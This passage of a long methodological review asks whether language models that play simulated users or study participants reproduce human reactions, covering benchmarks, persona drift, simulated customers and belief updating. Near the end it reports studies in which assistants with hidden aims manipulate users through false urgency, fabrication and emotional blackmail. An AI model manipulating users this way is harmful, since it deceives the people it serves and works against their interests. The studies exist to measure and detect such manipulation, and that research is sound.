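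The same simulator would still work well for choosing which pair to test on people, because it ranks all four pairs correctly. Archive correlations are good evidence for this use if the developer's pairs resemble the experiments in the archive.

The correlation between simulated and human effects depends on how much the human effects vary, as well as on the simulator's accuracy. A simulator might be right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the human effects have a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation will be about 0.89. If the effects all come from small changes of wording and have a standard deviation of only 0.05, it will be about 0.45, even though the simulator is just as accurate. A correlation of 0.85 across very different experiments therefore often won't hold across 20 rewrites of one answer about surgery.

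### The score of a simulator that never reacts

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing whether each simulated effect is close enough to the human one. In an equivalence test, they choose a margin in advance and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects. The simulator passes if the whole interval lies within the margin. But when the human effect is small, a simulator that always predicts zero can pass too.

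Shao and colleagues checked how much this matters for GPT-4. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, it passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero would also have passed on 42 of those 58. A simulator with no true effects but as much random noise as GPT-4 would be expected to pass on about 61 of the 156. The number of passes alone is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the experiments.

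In the other 16 passes, GPT-4's prediction was close enough to the human effect and a prediction of zero was not. The simulator with only noise would be expected to do this about 1.6 times. GPT-4 therefore did predict something about how people react, but most of its passes were on comparisons where the human effect was small.

The same reanalysis measured how often GPT-4 and human participants agreed on whether an effect was statistically significant. People showed no significant effect in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so a simulator that never showed an effect would agree with them 93 times. GPT-4 agreed 91 or 110 times, depending on how its standard errors were calculated.

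A newer model made a different error by predicting too small an effect. In a preregistered test, Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that gave people figures on how widely others shared their country's views on climate change. Sonnet passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions, but predicting no effect every time would have passed all four. People's average belief about others' views moved by 0.351 standard deviations, while the average in Sonnet's simulation moved by only 0.065. The researchers chose to emphasise this gap after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If the gap is confirmed, shrinking simulated effects by a factor learned from GPT-4 would make Sonnet's predictions worse.

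### Training models on past experiments

Researchers can train a model on the answers of real participants instead of prompting a general model. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. They trained two open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured the distance between the distributions of predicted and human answers for each condition.

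Before training, their best model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, had an average distance of 0.205, about the same as uniform guessing (0.203). Training reduced this by 26% to 0.151, compared with 0.174 for GPT-4o. The researchers estimated a practical lower limit of 0.125 by repeatedly drawing new samples from the human answers and comparing each with the original.

Results were better still when the model was trained on part of an experiment. Training a Llama model on three quarters of the conditions reduced its distance on the remaining conditions by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. This is the strongest case for simulation if a developer has already tested many versions of an answer on people and wants to predict responses to another.

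However, the score measures how closely a simulator matches the answers within each condition, so it may barely change when the simulator fails to predict the difference between conditions. In the surgery example, the shift from 60 to 57.5 is 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator that reproduced the answers to version A perfectly and gave the same answers to version B would miss the whole shift, but its distance on version B would be about 0.025, far better than any score in the study.

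This could also explain some of the improvement on unseen conditions. A model that has learned how people usually answer a question can repeat that pattern, and will do well whenever the new condition makes little difference. Kolluri and colleagues suggest, more favourably, that models may already be able to predict how conditions change answers and mainly need to learn the starting distribution. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the treatment effects.

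### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, made that comparison with three models trained only as general assistants: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They used an experiment on climate attitudes that tested 11 interventions with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each model received the profiles of real participants and predicted their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and how much they would do in a task that measured action.

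Li and Ji call a simulation statistically realistic if its answers resemble people's. Their main measure was the average gap between each participant's actual and predicted score on a 100-point scale. They then calculated how far each simulated treatment effect was from the human one, and compared both errors with those of two simple statistical models fitted to human data.

The language models did almost as well as the statistical models on realism, with average errors of 24.3 to 26.1 points compared with 23.0 and 23.7. Their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large, at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. The statistical models had an advantage because they learned from human answers, but the realism scores barely reflected the gap in accuracy on treatment effects.

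A simulator can closely match the average in each condition and still get the direction of the shift wrong. Suppose the real averages are 60 and 57.5, and the simulator gives 58.5 and 59. Each simulated average is only 1.5 points off, but the simulated shift is +0.5 when the real one is −2.5.

Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic results usually made estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji first compared prompts using only the control group, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Showing the model the answers of similar people gave the most realistic results in all three models, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason from a theory of environmental behaviour reduced the error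 in eight of the nine, but a researcher with only control-group data would have had no consistent reason to choose that prompt.

Realism also poorly predicted which countries' effects a model would get right. The rank correlation between the two errors was only 0.10 across countries, models and prompts. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments with 20,785 participants in total. All three models are small and fairly old, so the size of the errors may differ in current ones. However good the model is, matching people's answers will still be different from matching how those answers shift.

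One cause seems to be that the models tied action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 in people, 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and 0.75 in its answers with the theory-based prompt. A simulated patient who becomes more positive about surgery may become too ready to book the operation. An evaluator who wants to know how patients will act can't rely on a test of their beliefs.

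### Benchmarks from 2026

Several benchmarks from 2026 use stricter comparisons. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench, which rebuilds 12 well-known studies, including the disease problem, and scores models on 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. The researchers tested ten models under four conditions: no persona, an instruction to act as a participant, demographic details, and a life story.

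One score estimates how often the model and the human study would reach the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and in which direction. The best result was 0.589 out of 1, for GPT-5 Nano with life stories. A second score compares effect sizes and penalises errors in average level and spread as well as poor correlation. No model scored above 0.292 on it. By the basic formula for this measure, the simulator with the four invented effects would score about 0.18, despite its correlation of 0.998.

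HumanStudy-Bench compares models with the effects reported in the original publications, and for the disease problem the original effect is larger than later estimates. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect exaggerated human effects, but the scores are so low that this is probably not the whole explanation.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with shoppers in an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which tested three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models predicted people's brand choices well. The best, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.957 with people's choices across brands and promotions, and its errors were much smaller than those of a baseline that ignored the promotion.

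The same models did badly at predicting how many packets people would buy. The best model's average distance from the real answers was 1.467, compared with 0.641 for the baseline, which used the overall human distribution for every promotion. No model beat the baseline at predicting whether people would buy at all, and four predicted a purchase under every promotion. A simulated reader can therefore be accurate on one question about a text but no better than the baseline on another.

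Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. The surveys have no treatments, so the results show how well personas represent groups but not how those groups would react to a treatment. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest statistical baseline. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and larger models did no better. In one case, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

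On the international survey, the models also produced differences between groups in up to 41% of cases where people showed none. If this tendency carries over to experiments, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that a story sways conservative patients but not liberal ones, when it affects both equally. Bang and colleagues' party-line personas are another sign of this tendency.

Rebuilding an old study for each new benchmark takes time. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), by several of the researchers who made HumanStudy-Bench, describes a tool that turns a published study into a program that simulated subjects can run. The tool extracts the materials and procedure from the paper and marks unclear details for a researcher to check. Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew, and all of them finished, after reviewing 98 marked problems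 in total. This trial shows that researchers can use the tool, but it doesn't test whether simulated subjects behave like people. The tool may be most useful to evaluators because they can rerun the same study whenever a new model comes out.

### What models have read, and what archives lack

A model could score well on an archive by reproducing published results from its training data. This is probably not the main reason for GPT-4's performance on the 70 survey experiments, because correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before its training data cutoff. The noodle experiment avoids the problem almost entirely because its data were never public.

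The case is less clear for the journal experiments. Cui and colleagues argue that training data usually leaves out the full text of subscription journals, and that GPT-4 couldn't give accurate information about the articles. But abstracts, preprints and news reports often state the main result, and a model might learn a finding from them without being able to identify its source. Recognising a study also doesn't prove that a model can reproduce its result. In Shao and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one experiment in all 20 attempts, but failed to recall the published figure that participants had been shown.

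Archives can also become training data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trained a model on 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' archive, so those studies can no longer provide a fair test of the model. Kolluri and colleagues took their experiments from the same US programme that supplied the 2024 archive, so anyone testing their models on that archive would first have to remove the overlapping experiments.

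Journals' preference for striking results also seems to affect the archives. In Cui and colleagues' archive, 75% of the main effects with a clear direction were significant in people, compared with 40% of the comparisons that Shao and colleagues reanalysed. The archives differ in other ways, but selection for significance would produce such a gap. A simulator that exaggerates effects will look better on an archive full of real effects than on one where most presentations change nothing.

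Of the 156 comparisons, 93 were non-significant, but many of their samples were too small to establish that people don't react. For 63% of all 156 comparisons, the human data were too imprecise for even a perfect independent prediction to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. Passing at that margin takes at least 540 people per version. A researcher would need about 1,700 per version to have an 80% chance of showing that a presentation with no effect falls within the margin. An archive for invariance tests would need many pairs of versions tested on that scale, including neutral rewordings that should have no effect.

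## How changing the presentation can also change the simulated person

In an experiment on people, every reader has an age, a temperament and a medical history before the experiment begins, so random assignment can balance these traits between the groups. A simulated reader is created entirely from a prompt, which includes the presentation. The model has to infer any traits the persona description leaves out, and the presentation can influence what it infers. Two groups of simulated readers with identical descriptions may therefore end up with different traits.

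A persona prompt might describe the surgery patient only as 70 years old. One version of the answer gives the facts in a table, and the other gives them in a touching story about the retired teacher. If writers tend to choose stories for frightened readers and tables for readers who are comfortable with numbers, a model may have learned that association. It may then simulate a more anxious or less numerate patient after the story than after the table. These invented figures show how that could affect willingness to have the operation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

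| Version | Calm patients | Anxious patients | Share the model plays as anxious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 70 | 40 | 30% | 61 |
| Story | 74 | 48 | 70% | 55.8 |

The story makes calm patients 4 points more willing to have surgery and anxious patients 8 points more willing. If half the patients were anxious both with and without the story, average willingness would rise by 6 points. But the model simulates more anxious patients after the story, so the simulated average falls by 5.2 points, and the evaluator concludes that the story makes people less willing to have surgery.

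Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, derive a general formula for this error. For the two types of patient here, it becomes

Δ_sim = Σ p̄(x) [m_story(x) − m_table(x)] + Σ [p_story(x) − p_table(x)] m̄(x)

where x is a type of patient, p is the share of that type after each version, m is that type's average willingness, and a bar marks the average over the two versions. The first sum is the intended effect, +6. The second is the effect of the changed mix of patients, −11.2. Statisticians call this confounding, because something besides the treatment differs between the groups. It could also produce a shift when the story has no effect, or cancel one that the story does have.

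People also make inferences from what they read, but about the situation rather than about who they are. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a hypothetical country "a democracy" changed people's beliefs about where it was. If real patients infer from a relaxed tone that an operation is routine, that inference belongs in Δ_human, and a good simulation should reproduce it. The evaluator only needs to remove any change in who the simulated person is.

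### Prices that changed the customer

In the first demonstration, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), Gui and Toubia varied the price of a popular product in each of 40 grocery categories from zero to twice the regular price. They prompted GPT-4o mini to act as a customer and asked about things that an experimenter's price could not affect. At higher prices, the simulated customer said it had paid more last time, gave a higher price for a competing brand and gave the product a later expiry date.

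The simulated purchases were also implausible. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people bought less as prices rose. GPT-4o mini's simulated customers bought more as prices began to rise and then less, even when the researchers excluded a price of zero. A high price would discourage a customer less if it implied that they had paid a similar price before and that other brands cost as much. That could explain some of the pattern, but the simulated customers may also have distrusted very low prices for other reasons.

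These results show that a model can revise a simulated person's past to fit the treatment. But price is a fact about the product, so they don't show how much changing only the presentation would alter the simulated customer.

### Measuring drift in unstated traits

Lin and colleagues use the term "user drift" for the problem that changing the assistant's presentation can also change the simulated person. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two AI health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that discusses it in general terms. The model may simulate a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the less active man is more satisfied, the reason may be that his coach is better or that he is easier to please.

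They attribute the drift to training data, which mostly records what happened to people outside experiments. There, people who receive technical advice often wanted it, so the advice is evidence about the person. A model that produces a plausible continuation of the conversation will use that evidence, even though the evaluator assigned the coach.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In the first, each persona had the age and sex of a real survey respondent and read a statement that presented border security as either a high or a low priority. The persona then rated the priority of reducing illegal immigration. In the other two settings, personas discussed a book or film with an assistant instructed to be positive or negative about it, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Each persona saw both versions, in separate conversations. Most models played 100 personas,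 with 30 runs per version.

To detect drift, the researchers asked about traits that the treatment should not change, such as race, citizenship and political party. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it could not influence the main answer. For each persona, they calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' shares for each answer. In the surgery example, the share of anxious patients is 30% in one group and 70% in the other, so the distance is 0.4.

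Even without drift, this distance will average above zero by chance. For a yes-or-no trait with an even split, it averages about 0.10 with 30 runs per version and about 0.25 with five, the number of runs used for Gemini 3 Flash. An evaluator can estimate this baseline by giving the same persona the same version in two separate sets of runs.

Lin and colleagues found substantial distances across models and settings before any correction, though these varied widely in the conversations about books and films. They suggest that capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from context. Their evidence for this is mixed. The two smallest and oldest models drifted very little when discussing films, but the smallest of all, Gemma 3 4B, drifted most in the survey.

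Some of the measured drift may be realistic. A statement about immigration can't change anyone's race, but it might change how real people describe their ideology or rank other political issues, and both were among the survey's control questions. The treatments also changed more than presentation, since a positive and a negative account of a film make different claims.

The survey setting resembles issue framing, where Bang and colleagues found simulated effects several times as large as the human ones. User drift could explain part of that exaggeration, since a model that reads a news text about crime may begin to play someone who worries about crime. Personas with more detailed political views showed smaller effects, which fits this explanation. But Bang and colleagues did not measure whether unstated traits changed.

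### Describing the person more fully

The obvious remedy is to describe the simulated person in more detail, so that the model has less to fill in. Lin and colleagues asked each simulated user about two more traits after both versions, picked one set of answers at random from all the runs, and added it to the persona for both versions. They then repeated the experiment with the longer description.

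In the survey, adding details about the person reduced drift overall, but region, income, education and marital status increased it at first in several models. Religion seemed to help, as did questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employed many immigrants. In the conversations, drift fell clearly for some models but hardly at all for others, particularly GPT-OSS-20B. For the surgery patient, previous operations and comfort with percentages are probably better details to add than marital status.

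The estimated effects of the treatments changed during the first few rounds and then levelled off. This suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates, but Lin and colleagues did not compare the later ones with experiments on people, so they could still be wrong. Adding traits also changed the mix of simulated people, so the final effect may describe a different population.

A longer description can also make the simulated person less realistic. Gui and Toubia compared simulated purchases with those of real people whose traits they knew. With 14 demographic traits in the prompt, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. As they added more traits, such as risk aversion, numeracy and personality, the error rose again to about 0.20. They suggest the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt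 mentioned. When they stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, though real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. A simulated patient whose prompt mentions fear of hospitals may likewise base every answer on that fear.

Researchers can avoid choosing traits to suit the test by writing the person first. The questionnaire tool by Hazra and colleagues gives each simulated participant a biography that the model writes without access to the study. Such a biography won't prevent drift if it leaves out the trait that matters.

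Some traits are also hard to hold constant by describing them. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a persona's attitude to risk also changed its choice of phone-case colour. When the description stated a colour preference, such side effects were noticeable in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When it said the person had no preference, they were noticeable in 37.7% to 76.3% of scenarios, depending on the model, and detailed life stories did little better. The study varied the persona, not the presentation, but its results suggest that describing a patient as "neither anxious nor calm about surgery" may do little to keep that attitude constant. Giving every patient a definite attitude would be more stable, but would leave out patients who have none.

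Reminding the model of its persona during a conversation addresses a different problem: the portrayal fades over time. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), five kinds of prompt slowed this fading, but none stopped it. The fading need not bias the comparison if it is equal with both versions of the assistant, but it could if one version leads to longer conversations.

### Checking traits after the treatment

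The control questions in Lin and colleagues' study can also serve as a routine check. Dafoe and colleagues recommend a similar test for surveys of people, in which the researcher asks about background details that the treatment should not affect. For simulated patients, the check requires an extra set of runs for each question. The questions should be about facts that can't depend on what the patient has just read, such as whether they have had an operation before or studied mathematics after school. Current anxiety is less suitable because a touching story might make real patients more anxious while they read it, so a difference could be part of the effect.

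A failed check is good evidence of drift, but a pass is only weak evidence against it, because the questions may miss the trait that changed and a model can report a trait correctly without acting on it. Ren and colleagues asked models what preference the prompt stated and, separately, which option the person would choose. In 515 of 800 comparisons, the models reported the person's lack of preference at least 90% of the time, yet their choices shifted noticeably when the persona's other trait changed. Asking a simulated patient to repeat what the persona prompt says about them is therefore a particularly weak check.

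### Showing one persona both versions

An evaluator can show each version to different personas or both versions to the same ones. Using the same personas removes chance differences between the groups, so estimating Δ_sim takes fewer runs. Drift can still occur if each version has its own conversation, because the model fills in the missing traits afresh each time. Lin and colleagues used this design and still found drift.

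Putting both versions in one conversation gives the model a reason to keep the person the same, but the model, like a person who sees both, can then detect that the versions are equivalent and answer consistently. The evaluator might therefore report no shift even when the presentation would sway real readers. The order of the versions could also matter. Reversing it for half the personas would average out some order effects, but the comparison would be just as obvious.

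Models often recognise much less obvious tests. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes an audit of 576 simulation studies in which six recent models inferred the simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot. The audit covered simulations of groups, many based on famous games, so the rate for pairs of medical answers may be quite different.

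Recognizing the experiment may matter less in people. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Models can be far more sensitive. Bose found that naming the experiment in the prompt produced a large framing effect.

### Telling the model about the random assignment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to explain the experiment to the model. They argue that a prompt stating only the current price is ambiguous, because it could be read as a question about what customers do when a shop happens to charge that price or about what they would do if an experimenter set it. The two questions have different answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

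They told the models that the price was random, gave its range, and added that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the design. This explanation reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60% across several generations of GPT models. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large for a probability. Training the model on survey answers about other products reduced the error to 0.134 without the explanation, and to 0.113 when both the training and the test included the explanation.

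In the tests without training, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers, so the sentence explaining that prices were random may not account for all of the improvement. A fairer test would use the expert role both with and without that sentence. The change of role also matters for an invariance test, because in the Reddit study by Chen and colleagues, models predicted less persuasion as observers than when they played the person reading the argument.

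Telling the simulated patient that the wording was random would create another mismatch, because real patients don't know this and may reasonably infer something from a doctor's choice to quote survival rates. Gui and Toubia's prompt avoids this problem in principle by giving the information to the predictor and not to the customer.

The explanation may also fail. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between two investment funds on behalf of people with no colour preference, and stated that the brochure colours were random. On average across five models, risk-seeking personas were 95 percentage points more likely than risk-averse ones to choose the volatile fund when it had the vivid label and the stable fund had the muted one. Swapping the labels reduced the difference to 69.5 points. Three of the models accounted for this drop, and telling the models to ignore the colours did not remove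 it.

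## Conversations: simulated users compared with real ones

In a conversation, a simulated person has to write as well as read. A patient who receives the mortality version of the surgery answer might ask what period the figure covers, object that their own surgeon sounded more hopeful, or close the window. The patient's reply affects what the assistant writes next, so one unrealistic reply can change everything the simulated patient reads afterwards.

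Researchers have mostly compared simulated and real users on tasks such as returning an order or solving a maths problem. Good results on these tasks show that a model can stand in for a user with a goal, but they are weak evidence that the model changes its mind as people do. That similarity matters more for an invariance test, and fewer studies have tested it.

### Customers with a task to complete

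Two studies replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline, with real people. Normally a language model plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with customers simulated by 31 models. They looked at communication style, how much information customers gave at a time, how they asked for clarification, and how they reacted to the agent's mistakes. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people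 tended to push back. This made the tasks easier for the agent, so it succeeded more often than with people. The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously.

To score each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues compared its rate among simulated customers, M, with its rate among people, H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if people complained in 12% of messages and simulated customers in 4%, the similarity score would be 50. An overall index averages the scores for the four kinds of behaviour with a score for task outcomes and a score for ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.1, from 46.9 to 67.2.

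The behavioural scores depend only on overall rates. A simulated customer who complained as often as people do, but at random moments, would get a perfect score for complaining. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the simulated user responds to what the assistant has just written.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of the shop's tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they had run candidate tasks five times each with a simulated customer, then picked three in which the agent never succeeded, three in which it succeeded once, and so on up to five. The agent's average success rate on the chosen tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

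The averages are similar, but tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of the first gap probably comes from choosing the tasks on the basis of only five runs each, since the agent can fail five times by bad luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the second gap, because the agent's success rate with simulated customers across all the shop's tasks was 67.8%, so in new runs the success rate on the 60% tasks would be more likely to rise than fall.

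Errors were also larger for some groups than for others. Averaged across levels of difficulty, the gap between simulated and human success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans. Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated runs and removed cues to identity from the instructions. The differences therefore show that one generic customer represents some groups worse than others, but not how well a model would do if asked to play a speaker of a particular dialect.

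The same agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer, rising from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. The extra questions could matter a great deal in the surgery example, because a patient who asks more questions receives more information.

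The human participants in both studies were also role-playing. None of them had an actual flight or refund at stake, so real customers may be less patient than they were.

### Profiles of individual users

A fuller description of the user can make ratings from simulated conversations agree better with human ratings. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with an AI assistant on a maths problem or a document, then rated it. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations, and a model rated the assistants. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 combinations of assistant and problem difficulty or document type. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user's writing style and their knowledge or preferences raised these to 0.77 and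 0.70.

GPT-4o had extracted those profiles from the real users' conversations. This is a reasonable way to find out what a simulator needs to know, but an evaluator with a new group of patients would have to either collect real conversations first or borrow profiles from earlier users. For maths, the most useful details were about how the person interacted, such as message length and whether they asked for clarification. A typical persona prompt instead gives age, education and political party.

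The scores also measure an assistant's quality rather than its influence. A patient can give an assistant 9 out of 10 without changing their mind about surgery, or give it a 4 because it pushed them into a decision. The τ-bench results don't measure influence either, because the instructions fix what the customer wants. A simulated customer could behave perfectly in that benchmark and still be far too easy to persuade.

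### Objecting to the assistant

A simulated user can also object about as often as real users do, but to different things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with WildChat, a public archive of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated, had a simulator write the user's next message, and compared it with the real user's. The table shows how often real and simulated users doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said.

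| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna, the main simulator, objected more often than people did overall, but it objected to challenges no more often than to endorsements. Sonnet and Opus distinguished between the two at least as strongly as people did, but they objected two to four times as often. Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

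Luna seemed to be checking facts. It disputed endorsements 58.1% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position incorrect, and 16.2% when it judged the position correct. The difference was much smaller for real users, at 12.2% and 7.2%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

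After a challenge, Luna also often wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request. If all such messages count as objections, the gap between Luna and real users disappears. Another model read 40 of them and classified about half as the user insisting on the same point in other words. Counting only that share as objections would narrow the gap from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. The result also depends on the model that classified the messages. When Huang tried two others, one showed a gap in the same direction and the other showed almost none.

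Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of objecting closer to the human rate but did not make it more sensitive to the assistant's position. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. On the conversations tested, the difference between its rates of objecting to challenges and to endorsements rose to 12 points, compared with 10 for real users. But Luna still disputed about half the challenges that were judged incorrect, and it may have improved only because it was told to react to whether the assistant agreed.

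This kind of error could hide a framing effect. Suppose a patient has said that surgery is too dangerous. The mortality version of the answer seems to support that view, while the survival version seems to challenge it. Real patients may argue more with the survival version and so change their minds less. A simulated patient who objects only to errors would find none in either version and respond to both in the same way.

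Some comparisons are more encouraging. *PRISM-X* (Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which human and simulated users talked to assistants tuned to individuals. According to Huang, participants' responses and those of their simulated twins changed at similar rates with the factors under study. But adapting an assistant to its user can change what it tells them, so this similarity would not show that simulated users react correctly to a change of wording alone.

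### How far real users' beliefs moved

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice about everyday matters such as money, health or relationships. The study measured participants' beliefs before the conversation and again after five to ten exchanges, by asking them to rate their agreement with a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100.

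Across the six conditions, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim (such as making the user dependent on the assistant), a prosocial hidden aim or no hidden aim, each with and without a profile of the user. When it had a hidden aim, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. People's odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the aim was harmful.

Ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points, counting changes in either direction. Someone who goes from 40 to 55 and someone who goes from 55 to 40 each count as a 15-point change, although the two changes cancel out. The median change was close to zero, and the reported effect size (d of about 0.15) implies a net movement of only about 3 points. Some of the 15.8 points may come from people failing to put a slider back where it was. A developer who adjusted simulated users until their average belief moved 15.8 points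 in the assistant's favour would make them far too easy to persuade.

Shen and colleagues then asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the initial rating and the transcript. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and adding the person's demographics and personality made little difference. On average, the predictions were off by 14.3 to 16.6 points. Predicting that nobody would change would have been off by about 15.8 points, so only GPT-4o did clearly better. The models also had an advantage over a simulated user because they saw the real person's replies, and some people presumably wrote that they were convinced.

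In these results, a transcript revealed little about one person's change of mind, even to a fairly capable model. The models predicted final ratings as observers, so the results don't show how beliefs would have changed if the same models had played the users.

### A benchmark built on simulated users

*The Hidden Puppet Master* found that looking for manipulation in the text of conversations was a poor way to predict how much people's beliefs changed. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief changes, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

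With simulated users, the relationship looks much stronger. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in 1,000 scenarios, including consumer choices, emotional support and life planning. GPT-4o played a user with assigned habits and psychological weaknesses for exactly four turns. GPT-4o also scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies, such as false urgency, fabrication and emotional blackmail. A separate index measured how well the simulated user resisted. Across 65 averages, one for each assistant in each of five kinds of scenario, the correlation between total manipulation and resistance was −0.89.

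The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, because averaging over 200 conversations removes most of the noise that individual people add. The −0.89 is also weak evidence about people because the same family of model played the victim and judged the conversation, and a judge that detects a lot of manipulation may also tend to classify the user as giving in.

*CogManip* has human validation, but not of its simulated users. Experts screened the scenarios, and 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 conversations from six of the assistants, with two annotators per conversation. These scores can show whether people recognise the same manipulation as the automatic judge, but not whether a real user would have given in. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may lack the emotional fluctuations, irrationality and resistance of real people.

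The benchmark is therefore better at identifying which assistants attempt manipulation than which strategies work. Among simulated users, emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly associated with low resistance. In Google DeepMind's human studies, however, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour. A developer who relied on the simulated result might focus on removing the wrong passages.

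### Updating a known starting opinion

A simulated user has to update its opinion at every turn, so an error early in a conversation can affect each later reply. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a single update in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, then had them read three Reddit comments on each topic and answer again. Six models each simulated every participant, using the same comments and a persona that included the participant's initial opinion.

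For five of the six models, the final opinions had no significant bias in either direction, but their individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by a single point, while people occasionally made large changes. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating.

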